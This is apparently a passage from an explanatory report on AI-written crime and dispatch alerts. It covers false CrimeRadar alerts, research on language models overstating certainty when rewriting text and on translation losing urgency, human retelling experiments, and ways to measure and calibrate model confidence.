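Laura Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the newspaper that developers have much less recorded speech than written text to train on, and that little of this speech is dispatch traffic, which has codes and bad audio. Local vocabulary causes errors even when the audio is good. Dispatchers in Boulder use "fire rider" for a firefighter who travels in an ambulance to look after a patient. CrimeRadar published a report that a firefighter had gone to hospital after a medical emergency, adding that "the firefighter's condition was not disclosed". No Boulder firefighter was hurt that day. Jamie Barker of Boulder Fire-Rescue told Firehouse that the app had misheard the information, summarised it incorrectly "and then also made an assumption". Although the added sentence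 sounds cautious, it makes the error worse by implying that someone was withholding an injured firefighter's condition.

### Wrong labels and wrong places

A summary can also describe an incident more specifically than the dispatcher did. On 28 May 2026, CrimeRadar labelled a call in Park Rapids, Minnesota, as a sex crime, although the dispatch term was "officer assist", which reveals little about what happened. A local man says that the post falsely connected him with a crime and stayed online for two weeks. Ground News' *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation* (2026), an AI-written digest of local reporting, says that he complained to the state attorney general and was struggling to find a lawyer. A second digest, Ground News' *Case involving Park Rapids man shows dangers of AI crime apps*, adds that police filed no charges over the incident.

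Location errors are harder to spot from the text. In December 2025, CrimeRadar wrongly told users in Columbia, Missouri, that a 17-year-old had been shot downtown at 7:13 a.m. *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (Moyer) lists the places whose dispatches the app had used: Randolph, Jackson and Perry counties and "Genevieve County", probably Ste. Genevieve. None of these counties includes Columbia. KBIA notes that Randolph is north of the city, Jackson is in the Kansas City area and Perry is in the state's southeast. The police statement leaves open whether a shooting happened in one of those counties or the software combined several unrelated calls into one.

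In late February 2026, CrimeRadar reported an apartment fire in Longmont, Colorado. The city had received no report of one, and the audio linked to the post contained no location. The post later disappeared. A Texas volunteer in the thread started by KD0FEO described several calls from neighbouring counties that CrimeRadar had assigned to San Jacinto County. Radiant Glow had a similar fault soon after its launch, when a user found Philadelphia's fire channels listed under San Bernardino County, California. That error came from wrong channel labelling, not misheard audio.

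CrimeRadar's automatic address check can catch a misspelt street, but not a place that nobody mentioned or a real address that belongs to another incident.

### What the companies changed

BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, published an investigation in December 2025 into false CrimeRadar alerts in six states. CrimeRadar apologised for the distress the alerts had caused. The Shib Daily's *AI Crime App CrimeRadar Sparks Panic With False Alerts, Company Issues Apology* reports that the company also said it had upgraded its audio processing. Ground News reports that the company acknowledged "serious transcription issues".

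Transcription mistakes explain the errors in Bend and Orange, but in Columbia, Longmont and Frederick, a perfect transcript could have led to the same alert. A company that treats false alerts mainly as a transcription problem will leave the grouping and location steps unchanged.

Broadcastify tried to limit which radio channels were captured. In the thread *CrimeRadar has apologized for the distress caused by false crime alerts*, started by Enforcer52, Blanton wrote that CrimeRadar had removed sensitive channels. Another volunteer had been told that the block covered police tactical channels, and had seen no alerts from them since. But fire departments train on their own channels, and the false fire alert in Frederick followed in January. Blocking channels also can't exclude every drill. One contributor to the forum thread *Training Channels* pointed out that his agency trains on the same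 channels it uses for real emergencies.

Nextdoor added extra verification for alerts about mass shootings and wildfires. It also gave local agencies access to a map where they can flag or correct mistakes. Agency staff know whether there is a fire, but they can catch mistakes this way only if someone is watching the map.

Blanton was more cautious with Radiant Glow. In January 2026 he acknowledged that it was creating false incidents and said it was not yet sending notifications while his team tuned it. Later in KD0FEO's *CrimeRadar* thread, one contributor said he had built a local system that trains its speech recognition on local radio and has volunteers confirm each incident before an alert goes out. He gave no accuracy figures, but his design adds a check at the point where the Bend and Orange errors were easiest to catch.

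### Which errors could better wording have limited?

Hedges and attribution are useful when the software interprets the radio traffic correctly but the information in it is uncertain. Barker said that before crews arrive, even a correctly transcribed dispatch message may be incomplete or wrong. Six days before the Columbia alert, police in Marion County, Ohio, warned about a CrimeRadar alert for "shots fired" that proved unfounded. If a resident had heard fireworks and reported shots, "caller reports hearing shots, police checking" would have been accurate. KBIA's account doesn't establish whether the alert came from such a call.

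Most of the documented errors are of another kind.

| False alert | Could wording have limited it? | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Officer shot, Bend | Partly: "officer's alarm activated, cause unknown" was true | Replaying the audio |
| Shooter at Town Hall, Orange | No, there was no threat to qualify | Replaying the audio or phoning the police |
| Firefighter taken to hospital, Boulder | Partly: leaving out who the patient was | A list of local radio terms |
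| Teenager shot, Columbia | No | Comparing the channel's county with the place on the map |
| Apartment fire, Longmont | No | Withholding the alert, since the audio gave no location |
| Officer injured, Waco | No | Excluding the back channel or phoning the police |
| Commercial fire, Frederick | No | Identifying the exercise or phoning the fire district |

Wording the alert as "Possible shooting in downtown Columbia" would have been no improvement. "Possible" applies to the shooting, so readers would assume the location was confirmed, but the location was the unsupported part. Writing "possibly in downtown Columbia" would be little better, because it implies that some evidence pointed there.

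A second alert from Orange shows that careful wording does not guarantee accuracy. On 11 May 2026, a CrimeRadar summary stated that a crisis hotline had told authorities of a possible shooting near East Main Street involving a man and a woman, and that officers were trying to learn more. The summary included a hedge, an attribution and an account of what police were doing. The Athol Daily News reports that the police chief searched his department's calls for that period and found no match. The careful wording may have made the report more convincing to the people who shared it on Facebook.

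CrimeRadar's general disclaimer appears above the summary when a user opens an alert, so someone who reads only the notification doesn't see it. Deleting a false post also leaves readers unsure whether anything happened, as the Boulder police spokesperson complained.

### What the police say for and against the apps

Police chiefs mostly object to the apps, some more strongly than others. Jill Schlude, the chief in Columbia, said they "often rely on incomplete data, lack context, and can easily spread misinformation". James Sullivan in Orange called them "definitely a problem" and said people believe what they read and go straight to Facebook. Waco police asked residents to be careful but didn't tell them to stop using the apps.

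Sullivan also acknowledged that residents want the alerts because they wish to know at once why there are blue lights outside. Todd Dodge, the chief in Greenfield, Massachusetts, worried about accuracy but hoped the technology would become useful. CrimeRadar's account of an incident at a convenience store in his town on 30 July 2026 matched the details of the 911 call except for the time, which it gave as 6:32 p.m. instead of 9:32. Three hours is the difference between Pacific and Eastern time, so a clock setting may have caused the error. An error like that can mislead readers about how recent a sighting is.

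The apps' standard advice is to check with official sources, which creates more work for those sources. Greenfield's dispatch supervisor said that residents who call to verify an alert can tie up dispatchers needed for emergencies, and that dispatchers can't disclose some details. Departments may respond by cutting off public access to their radio audio. Frederick's fire district planned to train on a channel that isn't broadcast publicly, and one forum member said that five agencies in his area now intended to encrypt their radio traffic. Closing a channel to the public would prevent both false and accurate alerts from it.

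### Why nobody knows the error rate

These cases show how AI alerts fail, but not how often. Police statements and news stories follow a false report of a shooting, but not a correct report of a traffic stop. BBC Verify found false alerts by looking for them, not by checking a random sample.

The closest thing to a count of errors comes from Longmont. On the day of the false apartment fire, CrimeRadar posted about 60 reports in the area, and Firehouse describes several as accurate, including one about a fire in a highway median. One known error in 60 is about 1.7%, but reporters looked at that day because of the error, and there is no sign that they checked all 60 reports. The volume matters more than the percentage, because at 60 posts a day, an app that was right 99% of the time would still publish about four false reports a week in that one area.

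CrimeRadar attaches the original audio to its posts, so an outsider could check the transcripts of a random sample. The sample would have to be collected promptly, because the app displays only the last two weeks of incidents. Checking whether an event happened would also require police or fire records. The app averages 4.9 out of 5 from about 50,000 ratings on TownTalk Labs' store page, but those ratings can't replace such a check, because users who never learn that an alert was false have no reason to rate the app lower.

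The cause of a false alert is sometimes unknown. On 2 December 2026, police in Delmont, Pennsylvania, said that residents were receiving alerts through the location-sharing app Life360 about robberies, assaults and shootings that had never happened. WPXI's *Delmont residents report getting fake crime alerts in Life360 app, police say* (2026) reports that the police chief didn't know how or why this was happening, and nothing yet shows that AI wrote the alerts.

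Nearly every documented case is a false alarm, because residents and police notice those. If software turned a real shooting into a "medical call", or dropped a weapon from a summary, few people outside the dispatch centre would find out. None of the cases here centres on an error in a suspect's description. An alert that gave the wrong colour for a hoodie would probably never make the news unless officers stopped the wrong man because of it.

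## Does doubt survive when a message is rewritten or passed on?

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models remove doubt when they rewrite text. They asked five models to reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then checked whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original.

### Measuring a change in certainty

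The method starts from an idealised score, c, for how certain a text sounds, running from 0 to 1. The certainty difference between a source and its rewrite is:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain. If "he may have a gun" scored 0.5 and "he has a gun" scored 1, changing the first into the second would give a δ of 0.5. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ ≠ 0. It counts small and large changes equally and can be split into increases (δ > 0) and decreases (δ < 0).

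Finding c is difficult. Earlier researchers had trained small language models to score one sentence at a time, but the models' scores cluster near the top of the scale. One model gave 0.997 to a sentence whose findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 to the same sentence with the verb changed to "strongly support". Belem and colleagues therefore estimated δ directly by having a model compare the two texts side by side.

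OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the source or the rewrite presented its main finding more confidently. It received the two texts labelled only A and B, and chose one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B". Models can favour a text because of its position, so the team asked every question twice with the order swapped. If both answers picked the same text but differed in strength, the team used the weaker one. If they picked opposite texts, the team recorded a tie.

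To check the judge, the team had 129 people rate a sample of 240 pairs. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge's answers still followed the average human answer more closely than a typical participant's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. This makes the model a fair substitute for an average reader, but readers differ so much that the average is an imprecise standard. The human check also used only science texts, so it doesn't cover the radiology results.

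The judge sometimes reports differences that aren't there. In an early test, it detected 99 of 100 rewrites the team had made less certain and 91 of 100 made more certain. But among 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it reported a difference in 13. Some of the measured distortion is therefore probably noise.

### How often the models changed the certainty

The team used 397 scientific findings and 800 radiology sentences, half of which it picked because they sounded uncertain. The models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the findings for The New York Times and the radiology sentences for patients.

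| Share of rewrites with changed certainty | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

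When the team counted only the changes that the judge rated as clear, the rates for news fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. One of the older sentence-scoring models also produced lower rates, at 25% to 42% for the science tasks and 3% to 13% for radiology. The 75% figure does not mean that three rewrites in four turned "may" into "is", and the ranking of the tasks is more reliable than any single percentage.

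Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. But Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it, and GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty about as often as it lowered it on science. Under the stricter count, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

These averages include many sentences that expressed little doubt to begin with, but the uncertain sentences matter most for alerts. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings. In radiology, models raised the certainty of 25% to 30% of uncertain sentences, but lowered it in fewer than 16% of certain ones.

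People do this as well. *Against conventional wisdom*, an analysis of medical news, argues that researchers, press officers and journalists systematically remove uncertainty, along with other information, as a message passes from one to the next. It calls this removal of information "streamlining". Belem and colleagues ran their judge on news texts that people had written about the same scientific findings, and it flagged changed certainty in 23.9% of them. That is well below the models' rates, but the journalists weren't following the same instructions and may have known more about the research than a single sentence contained.

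Larger models had this problem too. On news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but the largest GPT-5.4 model did slightly worse than the smallest. On radiology paraphrases, all three Claude models changed between 27% and 29%, while GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, at 11.1%. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, but favouritism is unlikely to explain its result, because the older scorer ranked the GPT models in the same order. The team ran its experiments between March and May 2026, so newer models may do better or worse.

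Language models normally choose each word partly at random, but developers can set a model to always choose the most likely next word. With this setting, distortion on the science texts rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the added changes made the text sound more certain. A company selling dispatch software might well choose this setting, because it makes the software more likely to give the same summary each time it processes the same call.

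### When a model rewrites its own rewrite

Belem and colleagues also had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output to make five versions, and compared each version with the original. For science, most of the change came in the first rewrite, but for radiology it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Decreases in certainty stayed nearly flat, so the errors did not cancel out.

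In one chain, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The first step barely changes the meaning, and someone comparing each version only with the previous one could easily miss the drift. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific ones, so the models had more to remove. The team suggests this may have contributed to the difference but hasn't shown that it did.

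Alert software can create a similar chain by turning a transcript into a summary, the summary into a BOLO and the BOLO into a campus alert. Drafting each of these directly from the transcript would prevent distortions from building up, although each draft could still distort the caller's words.

### Why telling the model to preserve certainty wasn't enough

One possible remedy is to tell the model to keep the doubt. The team added three instructions to the science prompts, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

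The first two instructions reduced the number of changes, but increases remained more common than decreases. The instruction about certainty made the two about equally common. Among the paraphrases, increases fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while decreases fell only from about 24% to about 21%.

A likely reason is that the instruction affects the model's general tone. A model told to respect certainty may avoid words such as "proves", which lowers the average certainty of its messages, but nothing forces it to check each sentence against its source. Individual messages can therefore still be wrong even if the average improves. In dispatch, changing "possibly armed" to "armed" in one message does not cancel out changing "armed" to "possibly armed" in another, because different officers receive them.

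The paraphrasing prompt may have made the task harder than necessary. It instructed models to avoid copying phrases from the scientific text, so they had to replace words like "may", and few substitutes express exactly the same amount of doubt. Alert software has no reason to forbid copying, so it could keep the caller's "I think" word for word, though Belem and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest other remedies, such as showing the model examples of faithful rewrites or using a second model to reject drafts that change the certainty.

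Their main measure is also limited because it assumes that the rewrite keeps the claim. *Possible or Definite? (2026)*, a benchmark for clinical text, first checks whether the claim is still there. It then counts how many of the remaining claims keep the same level of uncertainty and how many become definite statements. If a caller says "I think it was a handgun", a summary that leaves out the gun and one that reads "armed with handgun" are both wrong, but this method would record them as different errors. The benchmark also compares an ordinary prompt with one that tells the model to keep hedged statements hedged.

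### How far the results apply to alerts

An alert describes one incident, so it resembles a radiology report on one patient more than a scientific claim about people in general. Distortion was lower for the radiology sentences, which is mildly encouraging for alerts. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model may fall back on familiar phrasing for scientific topics because its training text contains many confident statements about them, whereas that text contains nothing about a particular patient's lungs. It would also contain nothing about a particular man outside a pharmacy, so the same reasoning would apply to an alert about him.

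That explanation is unproven. The team measured how strongly models believed the scientific claims and found no meaningful link between that belief and how the models changed the certainty. The prompts also differed. The radiology prompts did not forbid copying, and the one for patients told models to preserve all clinical information. Some of the apparent advantage of writing about an individual may come from these differences.

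The rate could be higher for alerts. Radiologists express doubt in conventional phrases such as "cannot exclude", while a frightened caller may say "something black in his hand anyway", which may be harder to recognize as doubt. Alerts are also much shorter than the calls behind them, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. Length wasn't the whole explanation, though, because several models still raised the certainty of roughly half the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

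The team's study of longer texts is closer to the task of summarising a call. Models paraphrased 500 research abstracts and also summarised each one in a sentence. Between 15% and 25% of the claims that the judge could match changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The team has not checked this version of the judge against people's judgements, so it is doubtful that increases outnumber decreases by that much.

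The error will probably run in the same direction in alerts, because it did in most models and in both kinds of text, but the percentages can't be assumed to hold for dispatch. Measuring the rate there would require comparing real calls with the software's summaries of them, detail by detail, because a sentence about a suspect can report the hoodie accurately but overstate how certain the caller was about the gun.

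### What translation does to urgency

Emergency centres also rewrite messages when they use AI to translate calls and warnings. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) examines whether translation preserves urgency. Urgency is separate from certainty, since "he may have a gun" is uncertain but still urgent, and a responder needs to know both how urgent and how certain a report is.

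The researchers used ChatGPT to generate 100 short disaster scenarios and a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, to translate them into 29 languages. They then asked Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose model, to rate each version from "not urgent" to "critical", with the whole prompt in the same language as the scenario. One scenario reported a major gas leak in a residential area. The model rated it critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic.

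These ratings reflect both bad translations and the rating model's very poor grasp of some languages. The Chinese version of "major gas leak", for example, reads more like "atmospheric leak". In a separate test, the rating model's own translations into Amharic scored below 1 on a scale of 100, so it may not have understood the Amharic warning even if the other system translated it well. The experiment is a good reason not to let a small model rank emergencies in a language it barely supports, but it is weaker evidence that translation itself removes urgency.

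Ticona and Anastasopoulos report that people rated the scenarios consistently across languages. They recruited two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. Each person rated half the scenarios in English and the other half in their own language, so comparing languages also means comparing different people. A percentage the paper gives for the human raters also appears in its results for the model. The evidence that people were more consistent than the model is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

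In the same paper, the researchers tested four translation systems on COVID-19 texts in 30 languages, and three of them did better translating into English than out of it. NLLB-200 scored an average of 41 into English and 32 out of it. On those figures, an English-speaking call-taker would get a better translation of a caller's words than the caller's neighbours would get of an English warning. No system scored above 17 when translating into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and the researchers treat any score below 20 as a substantial loss of information. All four systems were openly available models, and commercial ones may be better.

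### What happens when people retell a risk

In an emergency, people still pass on much of the information by radio, phone or Facebook. Psychologists study retelling with diffusion chains, in which each person passes a message to the next, as in the game of telephone. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and discussed them with the second, who talked to the third, and so on.

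Most of the content disappeared. In one typical chain, 13 of the 30 pieces of information in the first conversation reached the second, and three reached the last, all of them distorted. People also added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Negative statements survived better than positive ones, so the messages grew more alarming as they got shorter.

Participants also tended to adjust the message to fit their own view of the danger, and the adjusted message then influenced the next person. The researchers described that influence with a simple equation:

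new view = old view + s × (message − old view)

Both views run from 0 (no risk) to 1. "Message" is the negative share of the positive and negative statements a person hears, and s is the fraction of the gap between their old view and the message that they close. In the experiment, s was about 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.58, and would then be likely to pass on a more worrying version. In the researchers' simulations, even a neutral message became alarming if it passed through people who were already worried.

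Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether showing people the original information would correct distortions from retelling. They ran 14 chains of eight people who wrote messages about either nuclear power or food additives, starting from articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Each chain split in two at the sixth position, where one person read only the latest message and another also read the original articles.

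Rereading the articles improved accuracy. Participants who had seen the originals distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who hadn't. But in the nuclear chains, messages stayed significantly more negative than the first ones even after participants reread the articles. There were only seven nuclear chains, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. If dispatchers behave similarly, giving them a transcript alongside an alarming summary would help them correct the facts, but the summary could still make the messages they pass on too alarming. It might be better to show them the transcript first.

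Both experiments tracked how negative a message was, which is different from how certain it was, because a person can be very sure that something is safe. The participants also had time to talk or write and no incident to deal with. The results fit the Tamir Rice case, but there the caller's doubts disappeared at a single handoff, not along a chain.

In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants could send one another "safe" or "danger" signals when a disaster might be coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. A retold message can become more reassuring as well as more alarming, depending on what people want to believe and what they stand to lose from a warning.

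### How sharing favours the most certain version

When people pass a message along a chain, they change it by rewording it. Social media can have a similar effect without rewording, because users choose which posts to pass on. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) analysed more than two million Twitter posts about scientific findings, scoring how uncertain each post sounded and counting how often other users shared it.

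Among posts by the same user, a post that was one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4% fewer shares. Users who generally expressed more doubt got about 10% fewer shares than users who expressed less, though those users may have differed in other ways. The comparison within one user's posts is stronger because it holds the author constant, but it still can't show that the wording caused the difference, since uncertain findings may also be less interesting.

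The team therefore ran an experiment. It had ChatGPT write a certain and an uncertain version of each of ten posts, then asked 292 people whether they would share them. People were less willing to share the uncertain versions, by 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect. They also trusted those versions less. The wording of the two versions differed sharply. In one pair, the certain version described a study that "unequivocally demonstrates" a benefit, while the uncertain version described one that "suggests" a product "might potentially" have it. No group saw a plain version with a single hedge, which is closer to what a careful alert would contain.

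A small preference can still matter if it acts repeatedly. Suppose that two posts about the same incident start with equal numbers of copies. One says "man with gun at station" and the other says "caller thinks man at station may have gun". If the hedged post gains only r times as many new copies as the other in each round of sharing, the certain post's share of the newest copies after n rounds is:

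1 / (1 + rⁿ)

With r at 0.96, the certain post makes up 60% of the copies after ten rounds. With r at 0.90, it makes up 74%. Even if every user copies the words exactly, someone who looks at the feed late is more likely to see the version without the doubt. This calculation is only an illustration, because Stavrova and colleagues counted each post's total shares and did not show that the penalty returns in every round.

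People may also share differently in an emergency. Someone who hears of a possible gunman near a school has a good reason to forward the message without being sure, whereas a doubtful finding about a food supplement can wait. Expressing doubt online can also cause problems. *Communication of Uncertainty about Preliminary Evidence*, a study of the Chinese platform Weibo during the COVID-19 pandemic, proposes that uncertain early evidence can help misinformation to form and spread. An agency can't assume that people will keep the hedge when they pass on its alert, so it has a reason to choose wording that still conveys the doubt after being copied.

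A similar selection could happen in dispatch, even though dispatch messages don't compete for shares, when several people call about the same incident. Suppose one caller saw "something black", another thought it might be a gun and a third said "he's got a handgun". If software fills a single "weapon" field from all three calls, the field can hold only one of these descriptions, and "handgun" fits it best. Even with perfect transcripts, the field would contain only the most certain caller's version, and that caller may have had the worst view of the man.

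## Can a model say how likely its details are to be wrong?

A drafting system could store a number beside "handgun" in the weapon field to show how likely the word is to be right. Developers have four main ways to get such a number from a language model, and each measures something different.

### Ways to get a confidence estimate

The simplest way to estimate how likely a detail is to be wrong is to ask the model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes several ways to do this. The model can reason about the question before giving a percentage, or it can list several possible answers and divide 100% among them. For the object in the pharmacy call, it might write "handgun 50%, phone 30%, none of these 20%". Listing alternatives tends to lower inflated percentages. But the percentage is still generated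 text, and it may reflect how the model learned to talk about confidence more than it reflects the content of the call.

Software can also use a table to convert the model's hedges into numbers, such as 0.7 for "probably" in "probably armed". The number measures how sure the wording sounds, so it depends on the model's style and on whoever made the table.

Repeated sampling measures how stable a model's answer is, without using what the model writes about its own confidence. The software gives the model the same input several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counts how often the answers agree. A second model usually compares the answers by meaning, so that "pistol" and "handgun" count as agreeing but "handgun" and "phone" don't.

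Finally, software can read token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model calculates for each possible next word or part of a word. If the model has to choose an incident type from a fixed list, its confidence in one type is:

confidence = probability of that type ÷ total probability of all the types on the list

Token probabilities are harder to use for free text, because a model splits the probability between words for the same thing, such as "pistol" and "handgun". Customers also can't access these probabilities for many commercial models.

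### What agreement between samples can reveal

Suppose the software behind the false "shooter" report in Orange, Massachusetts, had transcribed the radio call ten times and produced "shooter" in four transcripts and a person's name in the other six. The disagreement would have shown that the recording was unclear. The software would need to work from the audio each time, because a model that summarised the finished transcript ten times would probably have reported a shooter every time.

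Transcribing a call repeatedly can't reveal that the caller was mistaken. If a caller clearly says that a man has a gun, but the man is holding a phone, all ten transcripts will contain the same error. Agreement between samples therefore measures processing uncertainty, but not source uncertainty or staleness. Token probabilities have the same limit.

Asking the model for a percentage can capture some source uncertainty, because it can give a lower number when the caller says "I think". But the question has to be precise. For the same call, a model might answer 99% to "How likely is it that the caller mentioned a gun?" and 50% to "How likely is it that the man has a gun?" An officer who saw 99% beside "handgun" would probably take it as the chance that the man has one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that a single score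 isn't enough, because a model can be uncertain for different reasons that call for different wording.

### How to score the estimates

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the share of answers that prove right. The tester sorts the details into groups with similar stated confidence and calculates:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all details) × |share right − average stated confidence|

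Suppose a system extracts 100 details. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 90%, but only 35 of those (70%) are right, a gap of 0.20. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 60%, and 30 of those (60%) are right, so there is no gap. Each group contains half the details, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. All of the error comes from the 90% group, whose details officers are probably least likely to question.

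The Brier score averages (stated confidence − outcome)² over the individual details, where the outcome is 1 if a detail is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. A right detail stated at 90% adds only 0.01 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right detail adds 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The 100 details add up to 24.5, for a Brier score of 0.245. A system that gave 50% to everything would score 0.25, so this one is barely better.

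To be useful, a system needs both good calibration and discrimination, the ability to give right details higher scores than wrong ones. If the invented system gave 65% to every detail, its expected calibration error would be zero, because 65 of the 100 are right, but nobody could use those numbers to decide which details to check. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right detail has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The invented system's actual AUROC is only about 0.55.

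Yona and colleagues report that published methods mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. They simulated a model that was wrong a quarter of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of the right answers were discarded. An alert system that deleted every doubtful detail could therefore lose many true ones.

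### How accurate the estimates are

Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, using 500 questions from each of several datasets. The table compares confidence from a single response with confidence averaged over five responses for three datasets with open-ended questions.

| Method | Calibration error, one response | Calibration error, five responses | AUROC, one response | AUROC, five responses |
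|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then state a number | 0.235 | 0.121 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Divide 100% among several answers | 0.141 | 0.086 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Convert hedges into numbers | 0.254 | 0.146 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Averaging helped every method, but not in every case. On questions that required combining several facts, the small model Qwen3-4B was right about 26% of the time, and its single stated confidence numbers had a calibration error of 0.64 because it gave very high confidence to mostly wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's error on the same questions was 0.12, and averaging reduced it to 0.03. On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-5-mini was right 96% of the time and had an error of 0.01. Averaging raised that error to 0.11 because a few stray answers lowered confidence that had been justified.

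CoQA is the closest of these tests to summarising a call, because the model is given the relevant text. All four models had their lowest calibration errors on CoQA, at 0.01 to 0.16 when they reasoned and then gave one number. This is encouraging, but the passages are clean written text, and a transcript of a frightened caller on a bad line would be harder to interpret.

Small models are attractive for dispatch because they are cheap and can run on an agency's own computers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of a small Google model, reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the percentages they state.

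### Differences between languages

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared the methods in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. It tested 23 versions of openly available models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and then stated percentages. When stating percentages, the models favoured multiples of five and sometimes gave less than 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

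Token probabilities were no longer better calibrated than hedges when some of the models had to answer without a list of options. Their calibration error was 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedges, and both figures are poor. Token probabilities may therefore work better for an incident type chosen from a fixed list than for a free-text description of a suspect.

English had the best average results on every measure. Its calibration error was significantly lower than that of every other language except French, and language still made a difference after the team adjusted for accuracy. A centre that tests its software only on English calls can't assume that the confidence scores will be as reliable for a caller speaking Hindi. The team didn't test any languages with little training text, for which the problem could be worse.

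Speakers of different languages may also interpret equivalent hedges differently. The team asked up to ten native speakers per language to rate AI-written answers. Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to the confident phrases, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings to the least certain ones. The groups were small, and some differences may come from unnatural wording, since a commercial model wrote the phrases.

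### Does the wording match the model's internal confidence?

A calibrated number in a database won't help an officer if the alert just reads "armed with handgun". Faithful uncertainty means that the wording of an answer tracks the model's internal confidence in it. Yona and colleagues measure internal confidence by repeated sampling:

internal confidence = 1 − (share of repeated answers that contradict the claim)

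They then have a second model estimate decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the claim based only on its wording. For a response with several claims:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model processes the pharmacy call ten times and four of the answers contradict "handgun". Its internal confidence in that detail is 0.6. If "armed with handgun" has a decisiveness of 0.95, the gap is 0.35 and the claim's faithfulness is 0.65. If "may have a handgun" has a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap falls to 0.1 and faithfulness rises to 0.9.

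A model that usually has high internal confidence could get a good average score for faithfulness, the match between its wording and its internal confidence, by always sounding certain. Researchers prevent this with conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which gives every level of internal confidence equal weight in the average. A perfect match scores 1. A model that states everything as certain scores 0.5, which Yona and colleagues treat as the score for wording unrelated to internal confidence. They put current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

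However, scores above 0.5 can be misleading. If a model hedged every claim to exactly 50%, its stated confidence would differ from its internal confidence by 0.25 on average, so it would score 0.75 even though readers would learn nothing from its hedges. A tester should therefore also check that the wording becomes more certain as internal confidence rises.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tested three large commercial models with prompts designed to improve faithfulness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. These scores use a revised measure, cMFG*, which covers only the range of internal confidence that a model shows, so the 0.5 baseline doesn't apply exactly. Newer models may do better.

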